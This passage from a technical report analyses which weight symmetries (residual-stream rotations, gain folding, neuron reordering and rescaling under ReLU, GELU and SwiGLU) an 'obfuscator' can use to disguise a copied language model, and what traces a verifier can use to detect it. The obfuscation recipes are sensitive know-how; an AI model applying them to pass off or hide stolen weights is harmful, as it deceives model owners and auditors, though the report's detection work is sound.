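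The other symmetries can't remove the trace either. Changing the values of a head, or the order and scale of neurons, multiplies the writing matrices from the right, so their product with $(Q\mathbf 1)^\top$ on the left stays zero. The additive freedom is also gone, because anything written along $Q\mathbf 1$ would now enter the root mean square. The reading matrices are less informative. The normalised stream has no component along $Q\mathbf 1$, so the obfuscator can make them respond to that direction in any way.

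Small approximate changes could blur the trace while barely affecting the model. If the obfuscator makes the reading matrices ignore the direction and then lets the layers write a little along it, about 1 per cent of the stream's length, the root mean square grows by only 0.005 per cent. The smallest eigenvalue is then no longer zero, though still conspicuously small. Rounding the rotated weights to 16 bits has a similar effect. Weak directions can also occur naturally. When Carlini and colleagues examined the final vectors of GPT-2 Small, only 757 of 768 dimensions stood out from numerical noise at ordinary precision, and the others appeared only in 64-bit arithmetic. A handful of small eigenvalues is therefore not good evidence of conversion, unlike a single one clearly separated below all the rest.

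The same missing dimension shows up in a model's outputs, so it can be detected without access to the weights. The output layer turns $\hat x$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The offset and any output bias add the same vector of scores for every prompt, so subtracting the average over many prompts removes them. The remaining scores span $n$ dimensions for RMSNorm but only $n - 1$ for LayerNorm, because LayerNorm confines $\hat x$ to $n - 1$ dimensions. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in GPT-2, in Pythia and in two models that OpenAI offered through its API, ada and babbage. They did not find it in LLaMA or in Gopher-7B, which uses RMSNorm but has biases. Conversion and rotation preserve every output, so they also preserve the drop. A model that is described as using RMSNorm but shows the drop probably began with LayerNorm.

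Biases can be another clue. Folding the offsets gives every reading matrix a bias, and the converted model keeps the biases of its writing matrices. In the survey that Carlini and colleagues relied on in 2024, no open language model with RMSNorm used biases. Qwen2.5 has since combined RMSNorm with biases, but according to Sweeney only in its queries, keys and values.

Once both models are in RMSNorm form, a verifier can also estimate the rotation between them. Theus and colleagues do this for independently trained GPT-2 models and vision transformers. After converting both models, they collect the weights along the residual stream and use a single singular value decomposition to compute the orthogonal matrix that brings the two sets closest together. By also matching heads and neurons, and in their best results training the alignment further, they could move in a straight line from one model's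 weights to the other's with little or no rise in loss. The problem is easier for a disguised copy because an exact rotation exists.

### What quantisation does with the rotation

Most of the practical experience with these rotations comes from storing models in fewer bits. A few coordinates of the residual stream in large language models have values far larger than the rest. In 4-bit formats, a group of numbers shares one scale, so a single outlier forces the others onto a coarse grid. Rotation spreads the outlier over many coordinates. For instance,

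$$\frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 3 \\ 5 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector's length stays the same, but its largest entry falls from 8 to 5. The matrix in this example is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. Jokar (2026) explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that a Hadamard matrix with random signs reduces the ratio of the largest entry to the typical one from as much as $\sqrt n$ to the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$, or from 64 to about 4 at width 4,096.

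*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) folds the gains into the reading matrices and then multiplies one such $Q$ into the whole model. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, Llama 2 70B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rises by at most 0.47, and the model keeps 99 per cent of its accuracy on downstream tasks. At 6 and 8 bits, simple rounding causes no measurable loss in Llama 2 models.

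QuaRot's rotations of the residual stream and of each head's values are exact weight symmetries, but its other rotations are not. The method also rotates the MLP's neurons just before $W_{\text{down}}$, mixes the outputs of different heads, and rotates queries and keys after RoPE. The model has to compute these steps every time it runs, because the nonlinearity, the attention weights and RoPE, respectively, prevent folding them into the earlier weights.

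Among later methods, SpinQuant learns $Q$ and *ConQuR* (2026) optimises it with a different objective, again after folding the gains. Learning a rotation takes little compute compared with training a model. In *Activation Denoising* (2026), it took 73 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 122 minutes for Llama 2 13B on a single GPU, though the default there is still QuaRot's random rotation, which needs no learning. SliceGPT uses rotation for pruning. It rotates the stream so that the least important directions come last and then deletes them, which needs a different rotation for each block and extra matrices between blocks. The deletion is not a symmetry if those directions carry information. With 25 per cent sliced off, Llama 2 70B keeps 96 per cent of its accuracy on downstream tasks. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, also take into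 account each direction's effect on the output. At 10 per cent, this reduces the divergence between the pruned and original Llama 3.1 8B from 0.75 to 0.40.

An obfuscator can therefore rotate a model using well-tested public code, but a rotated model may also have an innocent explanation, which a verifier has to consider. Jokar finds that most competitive research methods for 4-bit models begin with such a transform, but companies use them less consistently. The large mixture-of-experts models released in 4 bits in 2025 and 2026 have no such transform in their weights, while some official releases of other models include SpinQuant's rotations.

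### Which models still use LayerNorm

Among open-weight language models, LayerNorm now appears mostly in older families. Guo and colleagues list GPT-2, BERT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT, and they found with their algorithm that every LayerNorm in these models can be converted to an RMSNorm. Llama, Qwen2.5 and the newer models compared earlier use RMSNorm.

LayerNorm remains common in image models. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies SliceGPT's conversion and a Hadamard rotation to three families of vision transformers, ViT, DeiT and Swin, before rounding them to 3 or 4 bits. At 3 bits, its ViT-S classifies 67.4 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 64.1 per cent for the best earlier method, though part of the improvement comes from a new training objective. In these models, too, a linear layer follows every LayerNorm and can absorb its gains, so all of the rotation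 takes place before the model runs and adds no computation.

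## Which RMSNorm models still block rotations?

An obfuscator can rotate the residual stream of an RMSNorm model only if a matrix directly after each gain can absorb it. Llama 3 meets this condition. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 don't, because they also normalise what each block adds to the stream, and no matrix directly follows those gains. In these models, the obfuscator can only reorder the stream's coordinates and flip their signs. Models that use one matrix for both input and output embeddings have the same limit for a different reason.

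### Moving scale between a gain and the next matrices

In a model that normalises only the input of each block, the normalised vector passes through the gains $\Gamma$ and then into reading matrices. Only the product $W\Gamma$ matters, so the obfuscator can choose any diagonal matrix $S$ without zeros on its diagonal and make the replacements

$$\Gamma \to \Gamma S, \qquad W \to W S^{-1}.$$

All matrices that read from the same normalisation must use the same $S$. Gains $(2, 0.5)$ with a row $(3, 4)$ give the products 6 and 2, as do gains $(-4, 1)$ with a row $(-1.5, 2)$. The example model has two normalisations per layer and one before the output layer, so this exchange between gains and weights adds 65 × 4,096 = 266,240 degrees of freedom.

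Folding is the special case $S = \Gamma^{-1}$. A verifier who folds the gains of both models removes the whole exchange. But the verifier has to interpret the stored gains as the model's code does. Gemma 2 adds one to each stored value, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) points out, so a stored zero means a gain of one.

### Normalising what a block adds

Let $y$ be the vector that a block's writing matrix produces, and $\hat y$ the same vector after RMSNorm without gains. Some models add $\Gamma \hat y$ to the stream instead of $y$:

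$$x \leftarrow x + \Gamma \hat y.$$

Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 still block rotations because they apply gains to the outputs of their blocks. *Gemma 2* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a model that normalises both the input and output of every block to make training more stable, and the model in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) keeps this design. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that normalises only the outputs, so its blocks read the raw stream. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts OLMo 2 among the models that normalise both, but the output gains block rotations in either case.

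These gains come after a normalisation and before an addition. The writing matrix cannot absorb them because the normalisation separates it from the gains, and the addition has no weights to absorb them.

The following derivation is original to this report. Suppose the obfuscator changes the weights so that the stream is $Qx$ instead of $x$, with $Q$ orthogonal. The block must then add $Q\Gamma\hat y$. If its new gains are $\Gamma'$ and its new normalised output is $\hat y'$, then $\Gamma' \hat y' = Q\Gamma\hat y$, or

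$$\hat y' = O \hat y, \qquad O = \Gamma'^{-1} Q \Gamma.$$

Both normalised vectors have root mean square 1. If $\hat y$ can point in any direction, $O$ therefore preserves length and is orthogonal. So $Q\Gamma = \Gamma' O$, and multiplying each side by its own transpose gives

$$Q\,\Gamma^2 Q^\top = \Gamma'^2.$$

The right side is diagonal, so every row of $Q$ is an eigenvector of $\Gamma^2$. If the gains all differ in absolute value, every eigenvector of $\Gamma^2$ lies along a coordinate axis. Each row of $Q$ then has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so $Q$ only reorders coordinates and flips signs.

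*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that the outputs of an RMSNorm with gains lie on an ellipsoid. Its axes point along the coordinates, and the gains set their lengths. Rotating the ellipsoid usually tilts its axes, and no set of gains can produce tilted axes. For example, with gains $(3, 1)$ on two coordinates, the normalised outputs $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(\sqrt2, 0)$ become $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(3\sqrt2, 0)$. A 45-degree turn sends the first two to $(\sqrt2, 2\sqrt2)$ and $(2\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$. For these to come from normalised vectors, both new gains must have magnitude $\sqrt5$. But the turn sends the third output to $(3, 3)$, and dividing by $\sqrt5$ leaves a vector with root mean square 1.34 instead of 1. A quarter turn works because it only swaps the axes and flips a sign.

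The assumption that $\hat y$ can point in any direction sometimes fails for attention. Gemma 2 27B has 32 heads of dimension 128, so its attention output spans at most 4,096 of the stream's 4,608 dimensions. Its MLPs have far more neurons than the stream has coordinates, so the assumption is reasonable for them. One MLP with distinct output gains is enough to block rotations in the whole model, because all layers share the same $Q$.

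A layer with 4,096 output gains in bfloat16 is bound to have repeats, because the format has only 128 values from 1 up to 2. But $Q$ can mix two coordinates only if their gains have equal absolute values in every output normalisation. OLMo 2 7B has 64 output normalisations, so two coordinates are very unlikely to match in all of them. Untrained models are an exception. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), that model's output gains all start at $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. When the gains are equal, $Q\Gamma = \Gamma Q$ for every rotation $Q$, so they don't block any rotation. The same is true of a model that Kim and colleagues trained with its output gains frozen at one.

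Sweeney found the same group of reorderings and sign flips for models whose gains stay in place. In those models, the obfuscator could avoid this limit by folding the gains, but that is impossible here. OLMo 2 7B is as wide as the example model, so the obfuscator loses all 8,386,560 dimensions of rotation. The first OLMo models didn't have this problem because, according to Walsh and colleagues, they used LayerNorm on block inputs and had no gains.

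In OLMo 2, $Q$ must be orthogonal because of the final RMSNorm before the output layer. If an obfuscator stretched each coordinate by its own factor, multiplied the output gains by these factors and divided the columns of the reading matrices by them, every block would work as before, but the final RMSNorm would compute a different root mean square.

Output normalisation does give the obfuscator one small freedom, because multiplying a whole writing matrix by a positive number has no effect. But it helps the verifier more, because the output gains move with their coordinates. Each coordinate in OLMo 2 7B has 64 of these gains, and comparing them between two copies of the model should show which coordinates correspond.

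Recent models still use this design. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 keeps OLMo 2's arrangement. Arcee Trinity Large and the model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) normalise on both sides.

### The original post-norm design

The original transformer normalises after the addition. It used LayerNorm, but with RMSNorm the update is

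$$x \leftarrow \Gamma\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x + \mathrm{Block}(x)).$$

The gain now acts on the stream. Its output goes to the next block's reading matrices and also, along the skip connection, to the next addition. Folding the gain into the reading matrices preserves its effect only on the first path. Suppose the gains are $(3, 1)$, the normalised vector is $(1, 1)$ and the next block adds $(0, 2)$. The sum should be $(3, 1) + (0, 2) = (3, 3)$. If the obfuscator folds the gains into the reading matrices, the skip connection carries $(1, 1)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, and the sum is $(1, 3)$.

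The derivation for output normalisation carries over, again as a result original to this report. Let $Q$ be the rotation of the sum before a normalisation and $Q'$ the rotation of the stream after it. The output must satisfy

$$Q'\Gamma = \Gamma' Q.$$

$Q'$ must be orthogonal, up to a common scale, because the stream is normalised again after the next addition. With generic gains, $Q'$ can therefore only reorder coordinates and flip signs, and $Q$ must apply the same reordering, possibly with different signs. The obfuscator can change signs from one block to the next by making some gains negative, but the reordering must be the same in every block. Only the last gain adds no restriction, since the output layer can absorb it.

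Without gains, post-norm models allow every rotation. SliceGPT's general algorithm puts the normalisation after the addition, so its theorem is correct for that design if there are no gains. But its method for removing gains requires the normalisation to come before each block, as it does in the models the paper tested. QuaRot explicitly states that it assumes this order.

Most newer models have moved the normalisation off the skip connection because normalising there makes deep networks hard to train. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) traces part of this problem to the normalisation on the skip connection, which blocks rotations and also shrinks the training signal that flows back along that connection.

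### One rotation for every layer

The obfuscator might want to rotate each layer differently, so that a verifier who works out one rotation learns nothing about the others. The skip connection prevents this. Suppose the stream is $Q_1 x$ before a block and should be $Q_2 (x + y)$ after it, where $y$ is the block's original output. Rotating the writing matrix turns $y$ into $Q_2 y$, but the skip connection still carries $Q_1 x$. For example, let $x = (3, 1)$, $y = (0, 2)$, $Q_1 = I$ and $Q_2$ be a quarter turn. The result should be $Q_2 (3, 3) = (-3, 3)$, but the model computes $(3, 1) + (-2, 0) = (1, 1)$.

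To repair this, the skip connection would need to multiply by $Q_2 Q_1^\top$, but a standard transformer has no weights there. SliceGPT adds these matrices because it found that the most important directions differ from block to block. In the example model, which has 64 blocks and 8 billion parameters, the matrices would add about 1.07 billion parameters, an obvious change in the architecture.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, tested what happens when rotations do not match. Their method is meant to let many parties train and run a model together without any party obtaining a full copy. Each party holds only some layers, and the system regularly inserts new random matrices between them, so that layers copied at different times don't fit together. When they joined mismatched layers of Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose above 60,000, about as bad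 as an untrained model. The method needs extra matrices on the skip connections and inside the normalisations, which increase storage by about 20 per cent per layer.

Long and colleagues also measured how rounding errors build up. After 10,000 random changes in 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity had moved by less than 0.01. In 16-bit formats, the errors eventually made the models unusable, unless the system kept a high-precision copy and applied the changes to that. An obfuscator has little reason to apply many rotations in sequence, because their product is itself a rotation.

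### Tied embeddings

Many smaller models save memory by reusing the embedding matrix $E$ as the output layer. The scores are then $E^\top \Gamma \hat x$, where $\Gamma$ holds the gains of the final normalisation and $\hat x$ is the normalised stream. Folding the gains turns the output layer into $E^\top \Gamma$, which no longer matches $E$. With gains $(3, 1)$, a token with the vector $(1, 1)$ would need the output row $(3, 1)$.

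The obfuscator could try to keep the gains and rotate the shared matrix to $QE$. The new gains $\Gamma'$ then have to satisfy

$$E^\top Q^\top \Gamma' Q \hat x = E^\top \Gamma \hat x,$$

which for an embedding matrix of full rank means $\Gamma' = Q \Gamma Q^\top$. This matrix must be diagonal, so if the final gains are all different, $Q$ can again only reorder coordinates and flip signs. This derivation, too, is original to this report. It applies even to models that normalise only block inputs, such as the first Gemma models, which share their embeddings according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024).

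The obfuscator can get around the limit by storing two separate matrices and changing a setting in the model's configuration. This costs memory. In Gemma 2 2B, the embedding matrix holds 590 million of 2.6 billion parameters, so a second one would make the model 23 per cent larger. In Gemma 2 27B, the increase would be about 4 per cent. (Gemma 2 would gain no rotations from this, because its output gains still block them.)

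Separating the matrices also leaves a trace. The rotated model has the embedding matrix $E' = QE$ and the output layer

$$U' = E^\top \Gamma Q^\top = E'^\top (Q \Gamma Q^\top).$$

Its two matrices are therefore related by a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are the original final gains. A verifier can fold any remaining final gains into $U'$ and solve for this matrix by least squares. The vocabulary is much larger than the width of the stream, so a close fit would be very unlikely if training had adjusted the two matrices separately.

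### Rescaling the whole stream

The obfuscator can also rescale the stream without rotating it, by multiplying the embeddings and every writing matrix by the same positive number $c$. This multiplies the stream by $c$, and each RMSNorm divides the factor out. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes the blocks as insensitive to the length of the stream vector. *GeoNorm* (2026) uses the same property to show that dividing the stream by a number that depends on depth leaves the final normalised output unchanged.

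The details depend on the design:

- If the model normalises block outputs, the obfuscator has to multiply the output gains instead of the writing matrices.
- In OLMo 2, the reading matrices must also be divided by $c$, because no normalisation precedes them.
- With tied embeddings, the final gains must be divided by $c$.

In each case, this adds one degree of freedom for the whole model. Gemma 4 may allow more, because each block has an extra scalar that keeps activations within the range of a 16-bit format. If this scalar multiplies the whole stream, the obfuscator can choose a different scale after each block.

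van Breugel and colleagues go further in FPTQuant and scale each token's stream by its own factor, to make the values easier to round. They normalise the stream itself and multiply each block's output by the matching factor. The final RMSNorm removes whatever scale is left. The model has to compute these factors as it runs, so this is not a weight symmetry. They say that the method applies to all modern transformers, but it requires a normalisation before each block, which OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 lack.

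The small constant in RMSNorm, $\varepsilon$, makes rescaling slightly inexact. For a rescaled stream,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(cx) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2) + \varepsilon/c^2}},$$

so multiplying the stream by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by $c^2$. A typical value is $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, which *SiameseNorm* (2026) uses for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows the effect on a vector with root mean square 0.1.

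| Scale $c$ | Root mean square after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999995 |
| 1 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 |

Scaling up is therefore nearly harmless, but scaling down can noticeably change short vectors. The same caution applies to scaling a writing matrix before an output normalisation. In OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, the size of the MLP's output varies widely on unusual tokens, according to *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026), so a scale that is safe for most tokens may not be safe for all.

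The obfuscator could make the rescaling exact by also multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $c^2$. But $\varepsilon$ is usually a setting in the configuration file, where an unusual value would stand out.

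## Which changes to MLP neurons are free under ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU?

An obfuscator can also rewrite each MLP's weights without changing the residual stream. It can reorder the neurons of any MLP, and the activation function determines what else it can do. In a ReLU MLP, it can multiply a neuron's input weights by any positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. This does not work with plain GELU or SiLU. In a SwiGLU MLP, it can multiply a neuron's up row by any nonzero number and divide its output weights by the same number, but it has to leave the gate row unchanged.

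### What can pass through an activation

Suppose the obfuscator replaces $W_{\text{up}}$ by $A W_{\text{up}}$, where $A$ is invertible. The activation $f$ then receives $Az$ instead of $z$. The next matrix can undo the change if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$f(Az) = B f(z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

because then $W_{\text{down}} B^{-1} f(Az) = W_{\text{down}} f(z)$. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the matrices $A$ with this property the intertwiner group of the activation. They worked out the group for several activations:

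| Activation | Allowed $A$ | Matching $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix | $A$ |
| ReLU | reordering with positive scales | $A$ |
| Power, $z^k$ | reordering with nonzero scales | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $k$ |
| Sigmoid | reordering | $A$ |

To test the rule, Godfrey and colleagues took a small image classifier with ReLU and multiplied the weights before one activation by a random matrix. They froze that layer and all earlier ones, then retrained the rest. The classifier lost significantly less accuracy when the matrix came from the ReLU group than when it was a random rotation. Retraining can partly repair a change that is not a symmetry, so the measured difference is probably smaller than the real one.

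They also used a matrix from the ReLU group to connect the early layers of one classifier to the late layers of a separately trained one. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent, but an unrestricted matrix did clearly better. The neurons of independently trained networks are therefore not just reordered and rescaled copies of each other. If a verifier finds that two models' neurons match in this way, the match is probably not a coincidence.

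### Scaling a ReLU neuron

Write a neuron's up row as $u$, its bias as $b$ and its down column as $w$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $c$, the obfuscator can make the replacements

$$u \to cu, \qquad b \to cb, \qquad w \to w/c,$$

as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's input is 2 and its down column has the single entry 3, so it outputs 6. Doubling the row and halving the column gives 4 × 1.5 = 6. With $c = -1$, ReLU would receive −2 and the output would be zero.

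Apart from reordering, nothing else passes through ReLU. Let $e_j$ be the vector with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. ReLU turns $-e_j$ into zero, so it must also turn $-Ae_j$ into zero, which means that $A$ has no negative entries. ReLU turns $e_j - e_k$ into $e_j$, so $A(e_j - e_k)$ and $Ae_j$ must give the same result. In row $i$, this requires

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A_{ij} - A_{ik}) = A_{ij}.$$

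If $A_{ij}$ is positive, $A_{ik}$ has to be zero for every $k \neq j$, so each row of $A$ has only one nonzero entry. This means $A$ reorders the neurons and scales them by positive numbers.

Some language models square the output of ReLU. Scaling the input by $c$ then multiplies the output by $c^2$, so the obfuscator has to divide the down column by $c^2$. In the example, the neuron outputs 4 × 3 = 12, and doubling the row gives 16 × 3/4 = 12. Zhao and colleagues give the general rule that if scaling the input by $c$ multiplies the activation's output by $c^\alpha$, the next matrix needs the factor $c^{-\alpha}$.

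Quantisation researchers have used ReLU scaling since at least 2019, when Nagel and others used it to move scale between the layers of convolutional networks before rounding the weights. Van Breugel and colleagues credit this earlier work.

### Why plain GELU and SiLU neurons cannot be scaled

GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU. Both are close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Suppose that $f(cz) = b f(z)$ for every $z$, with some number $b$ other than zero. If $c$ were negative, the left side would approach zero as $z$ grows, while the right side would not. So $c$ is positive, and comparing the two sides at large $z$ gives $b = c$. But

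$$\mathrm{SiLU}(cz) = cz\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(cz), \qquad c\,\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = cz\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z),$$

and these agree for every $z$ only if $c = 1$. The argument also works for GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For an input of 2, SiLU gives 1.76. Doubling the row and halving the column gives SiLU(4)/2 = 1.96.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) also concludes that GELU and SiLU allow no scaling factor other than one. Theus and colleagues accordingly allow only reordering when they match neurons in GELU layers, such as those in GPT-2.

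Flipping a neuron's sign comes closer to working, because

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(z) - z,$$

and the same identity holds for GELU. If the obfuscator replaces $u$ by $-u$ and keeps $w$, the output changes by $-w\,(u \cdot x)$. This error is linear in $x$, so the errors of several flipped neurons could cancel each other. They do so only if the matrices $w u^\top$ of these neurons add up to zero, which does not happen for generic weights.

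### SwiGLU neurons

A SwiGLU neuron has a gate row $g$ as well as an up row $u$ and a down column $w$. It adds

$$w\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x) = w\,(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(g \cdot x)$$

to the residual stream. As in any gated MLP, the obfuscator can reorder the neurons only by moving all three parts together.

Nothing acts on $u \cdot x$ except a multiplication, so the obfuscator can make the replacements

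$$u \to cu, \qquad w \to w/c$$

for any nonzero $c$, including negative numbers. Any bias on the up row has to change by the same factor as the row. If $c$ is a power of two, the outputs normally stay identical to the last bit, because floating-point numbers store powers of two separately.

Scaling the gate row changes the neuron's output because it changes the sigmoid. Rescaling the up row or the down column can't correct this, since only the product of their two scale factors affects the output. Exchanging the gate and up rows also changes the output, because the sigmoid would then depend on $u \cdot x$.

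The table shows these changes for an input $x$ with $g \cdot x = 2$ and $u \cdot x = -3$, and a down column with the single entry 1. The plain ReLU neuron has a pre-activation of 2 and the same down column. The table's last two columns use ReLU or no activation in the gate instead of SiLU.

| Change | Plain ReLU | SwiGLU | ReLU gate | No activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −5.28 | −6 | −6 |
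| Up row times −2, down column divided by −2 | no separate up row | −5.28 | −6 | −6 |
| Activated row doubled, down column halved | 2 | −5.89 | −6 | −6 |
| Signs of activated row and down column flipped | 0 | −0.72 | 0 | −6 |
| Gate and up rows exchanged | no gate row | −0.28 | 0 | −6 |

With a ReLU gate, the obfuscator can scale each neuron's gate row by any positive number and its up row by any nonzero number. Without an activation, both scales can be negative, and the two rows can also be swapped. A GELU gate, which Gemma models use, has the same limits as a SiLU gate.

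Small changes to the gate's scale are nearly free. Multiplying a gate row by 1.01 and dividing the down column by 1.01 changes the neuron's activation by at most 0.0044, before the multiplication by $u \cdot x$. A verifier who compares outputs loosely could mistake this for an exact symmetry. The change in activation stays bounded even for much larger factors, because the neuron approaches one with a ReLU gate as the factor grows, and SiLU and ReLU never differ by more than about 0.28.

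### Why neurons cannot compensate for each other

The arguments so far cover changes to one neuron at a time. For generic weights, an obfuscator also cannot change many gate rows at once so that the errors cancel in the sum. The proof uses complex numbers.

The denominator of the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is never zero for real $z$, but it is zero at every odd multiple of $\pi\mathrm{i}$. If the coordinates of $x$ can be complex, a SwiGLU neuron therefore becomes infinite wherever $g \cdot x$ is one of these values. Two MLPs that agree on all real inputs also agree on complex ones, so they must become infinite at the same inputs.

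If no two gate rows in an MLP are equal or opposite, each neuron becomes infinite at some complex inputs where no other neuron can cancel it. Any other MLP that computes the same function must therefore have a matching neuron with gate row $g$ or $-g$. Any other scale would change where the neuron becomes infinite. For example, doubling $g$ would move the first infinite values from $g \cdot x = \pm\pi\mathrm{i}$ to $\pm\pi\mathrm{i}/2$. How fast a neuron grows near these inputs depends on $w\,(u \cdot x)$, so the matching neuron must also have the same matrix $w u^\top$. Its other weights must therefore be $cu$ and $w/c$ for some nonzero $c$.

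Flipping the sign of a gate row passes this test but leaves the error $-w\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, by the same identity as for plain SiLU. For generic weights, these errors do not cancel across any set of flipped neurons, so reordering and up-row scaling are the only symmetries of a SwiGLU MLP on its own. The proof also covers plain SiLU, but not GELU, because GELU is finite for every complex input.

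Special weights allow more, as they do in attention:

- If two neurons have the same gate row, only the sum of their two matrices $w u^\top$ matters. The obfuscator can multiply their up rows by any invertible two-by-two matrix and their down columns by its inverse.
- If a gate row is zero, SiLU outputs zero, so the neuron's up row and down column can take any values.
- If a down column is zero, the neuron's gate and up rows can take any values.

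An unused neuron also makes room to split another neuron in two. Theus and colleagues describe this for ReLU, where the output of a neuron with input $z$ equals the summed outputs of two neurons with inputs $\alpha z$ and $(1 - \alpha)z$, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In a SwiGLU MLP, the obfuscator can give both neurons the original gate row and choose up rows that sum to the original up row. Without an unused neuron, splitting widens the MLP and changes the shapes of its weight matrices.

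### The freedom in one layer

Each MLP in the example model has 14,336 neurons and therefore 14,336 continuous dimensions of rescaling. Specifying one of their $14{,}336!$ orderings takes about 177,000 bits.

| MLP with 14,336 neurons | Continuous dimensions |
|---|---|
| Plain GELU or SiLU | 0 |
| Plain ReLU or squared ReLU | 14,336 |
| SwiGLU | 14,336 |
| ReLU gate or no activation in the gate | 28,672 |

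Reordering alone makes a direct comparison useless, because after a random shuffle almost every row is compared with a row from a different neuron. Rescaling also changes $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$. If the obfuscator flips the sign of half the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$, the matrix's overall cosine similarity with the original is close to zero even after a verifier has found the right order. But the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ are only reordered, so they are a natural starting point for matching neurons.

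### Why neurons cannot rotate

Rotating the neurons would mix them and so would hide individual gate rows. Write $h$ for the vector of all activations in a SwiGLU MLP, just before $W_{\text{down}}$. For any orthogonal matrix $R$,

$$W_{\text{down}} h = (W_{\text{down}} R^\top)(R h).$$

The obfuscator can multiply $R^\top$ into $W_{\text{down}}$, but would also have to multiply $R$ into the matrices before the activation. According to *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026), this fails because SiLU acts on each entry separately, while $R$ mixes entries, and because the entrywise product of two rotated vectors differs from the rotation of their entrywise product.

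Even without an activation, the elementwise product blocks rotations. If both vectors are $(1, 0)$, their product is also $(1, 0)$, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating both vectors first and then multiplying them gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Using different matrices for the two vectors does not help. Suppose that

$$(Ap) \odot (Bq) = C(p \odot q)$$

for all vectors $p$ and $q$, with $A$, $B$ and $C$ invertible. Entry $i$ of the left side contains the term $A_{ij} B_{ik}\, p_j q_k$ for every $j$ and $k$. The right side has no terms with $j \neq k$, so if $A_{ij}$ is not zero, every $B_{ik}$ with $k \neq j$ must be zero. Both matrices therefore have one nonzero entry per row, in the same places. They reorder the coordinates in the same way and may scale them differently.

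Bento and Seabra's quantisation method, like QuaRot, rotates the neurons as the model runs. To limit the extra computation, they rotate neurons in blocks of 64, which adds 3.2 to 5.1 per cent to the running time of an MLP with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B. Together with a rotation of the values, which adds no running time, and a short training run, this lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights from 11.16 to 5.45, measured on a single passage of 2,048 tokens. When activations were also in 4 bits, the model's average accuracy on reasoning tasks did not improve.

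FPTQuant (van Breugel et al.) scales each row of the up projection and merges the inverse into $W_{\text{down}}$, which is free. It then mixes the scaled neurons with a Hadamard matrix, which isn't free because it has to be applied at run time.

### SwiGLU with clamping

Some recent models clip large values inside SwiGLU to keep training stable. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) limit $u \cdot x$ to between −10 and 10 and cap the gate's value at 10. According to the paper, this removes outliers without hurting performance.

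The limit on $u \cdot x$ breaks up-row scaling, where the obfuscator multiplies the up row by $c$ and divides the down column by $c$. Suppose $u \cdot x = 8$ and $c = 2$. The new value is 16, which the model clips to 10, and the halved down column turns that into 5 instead of 8. If a neuron's $u \cdot x$ can reach the whole range from −10 to 10, the clipped value divided by $c$ must still cover that range, so only $c = 1$ and $c = -1$ remain. The cap on the gate removes no further symmetries, because the gate row could not be rescaled even without it.

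OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models go a step further. In a footnote, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls their SwiGLU "unconventional" and mentions clamping and a residual connection. The details are in the code, of which Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py* is one copy. With $z_g$ for the gate's value after a cap at 7 and $z_u$ for the up value after clamping to the range from −7 to 7, a neuron computes

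$$(z_u + 1)\, z_g\, \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.702\, z_g).$$

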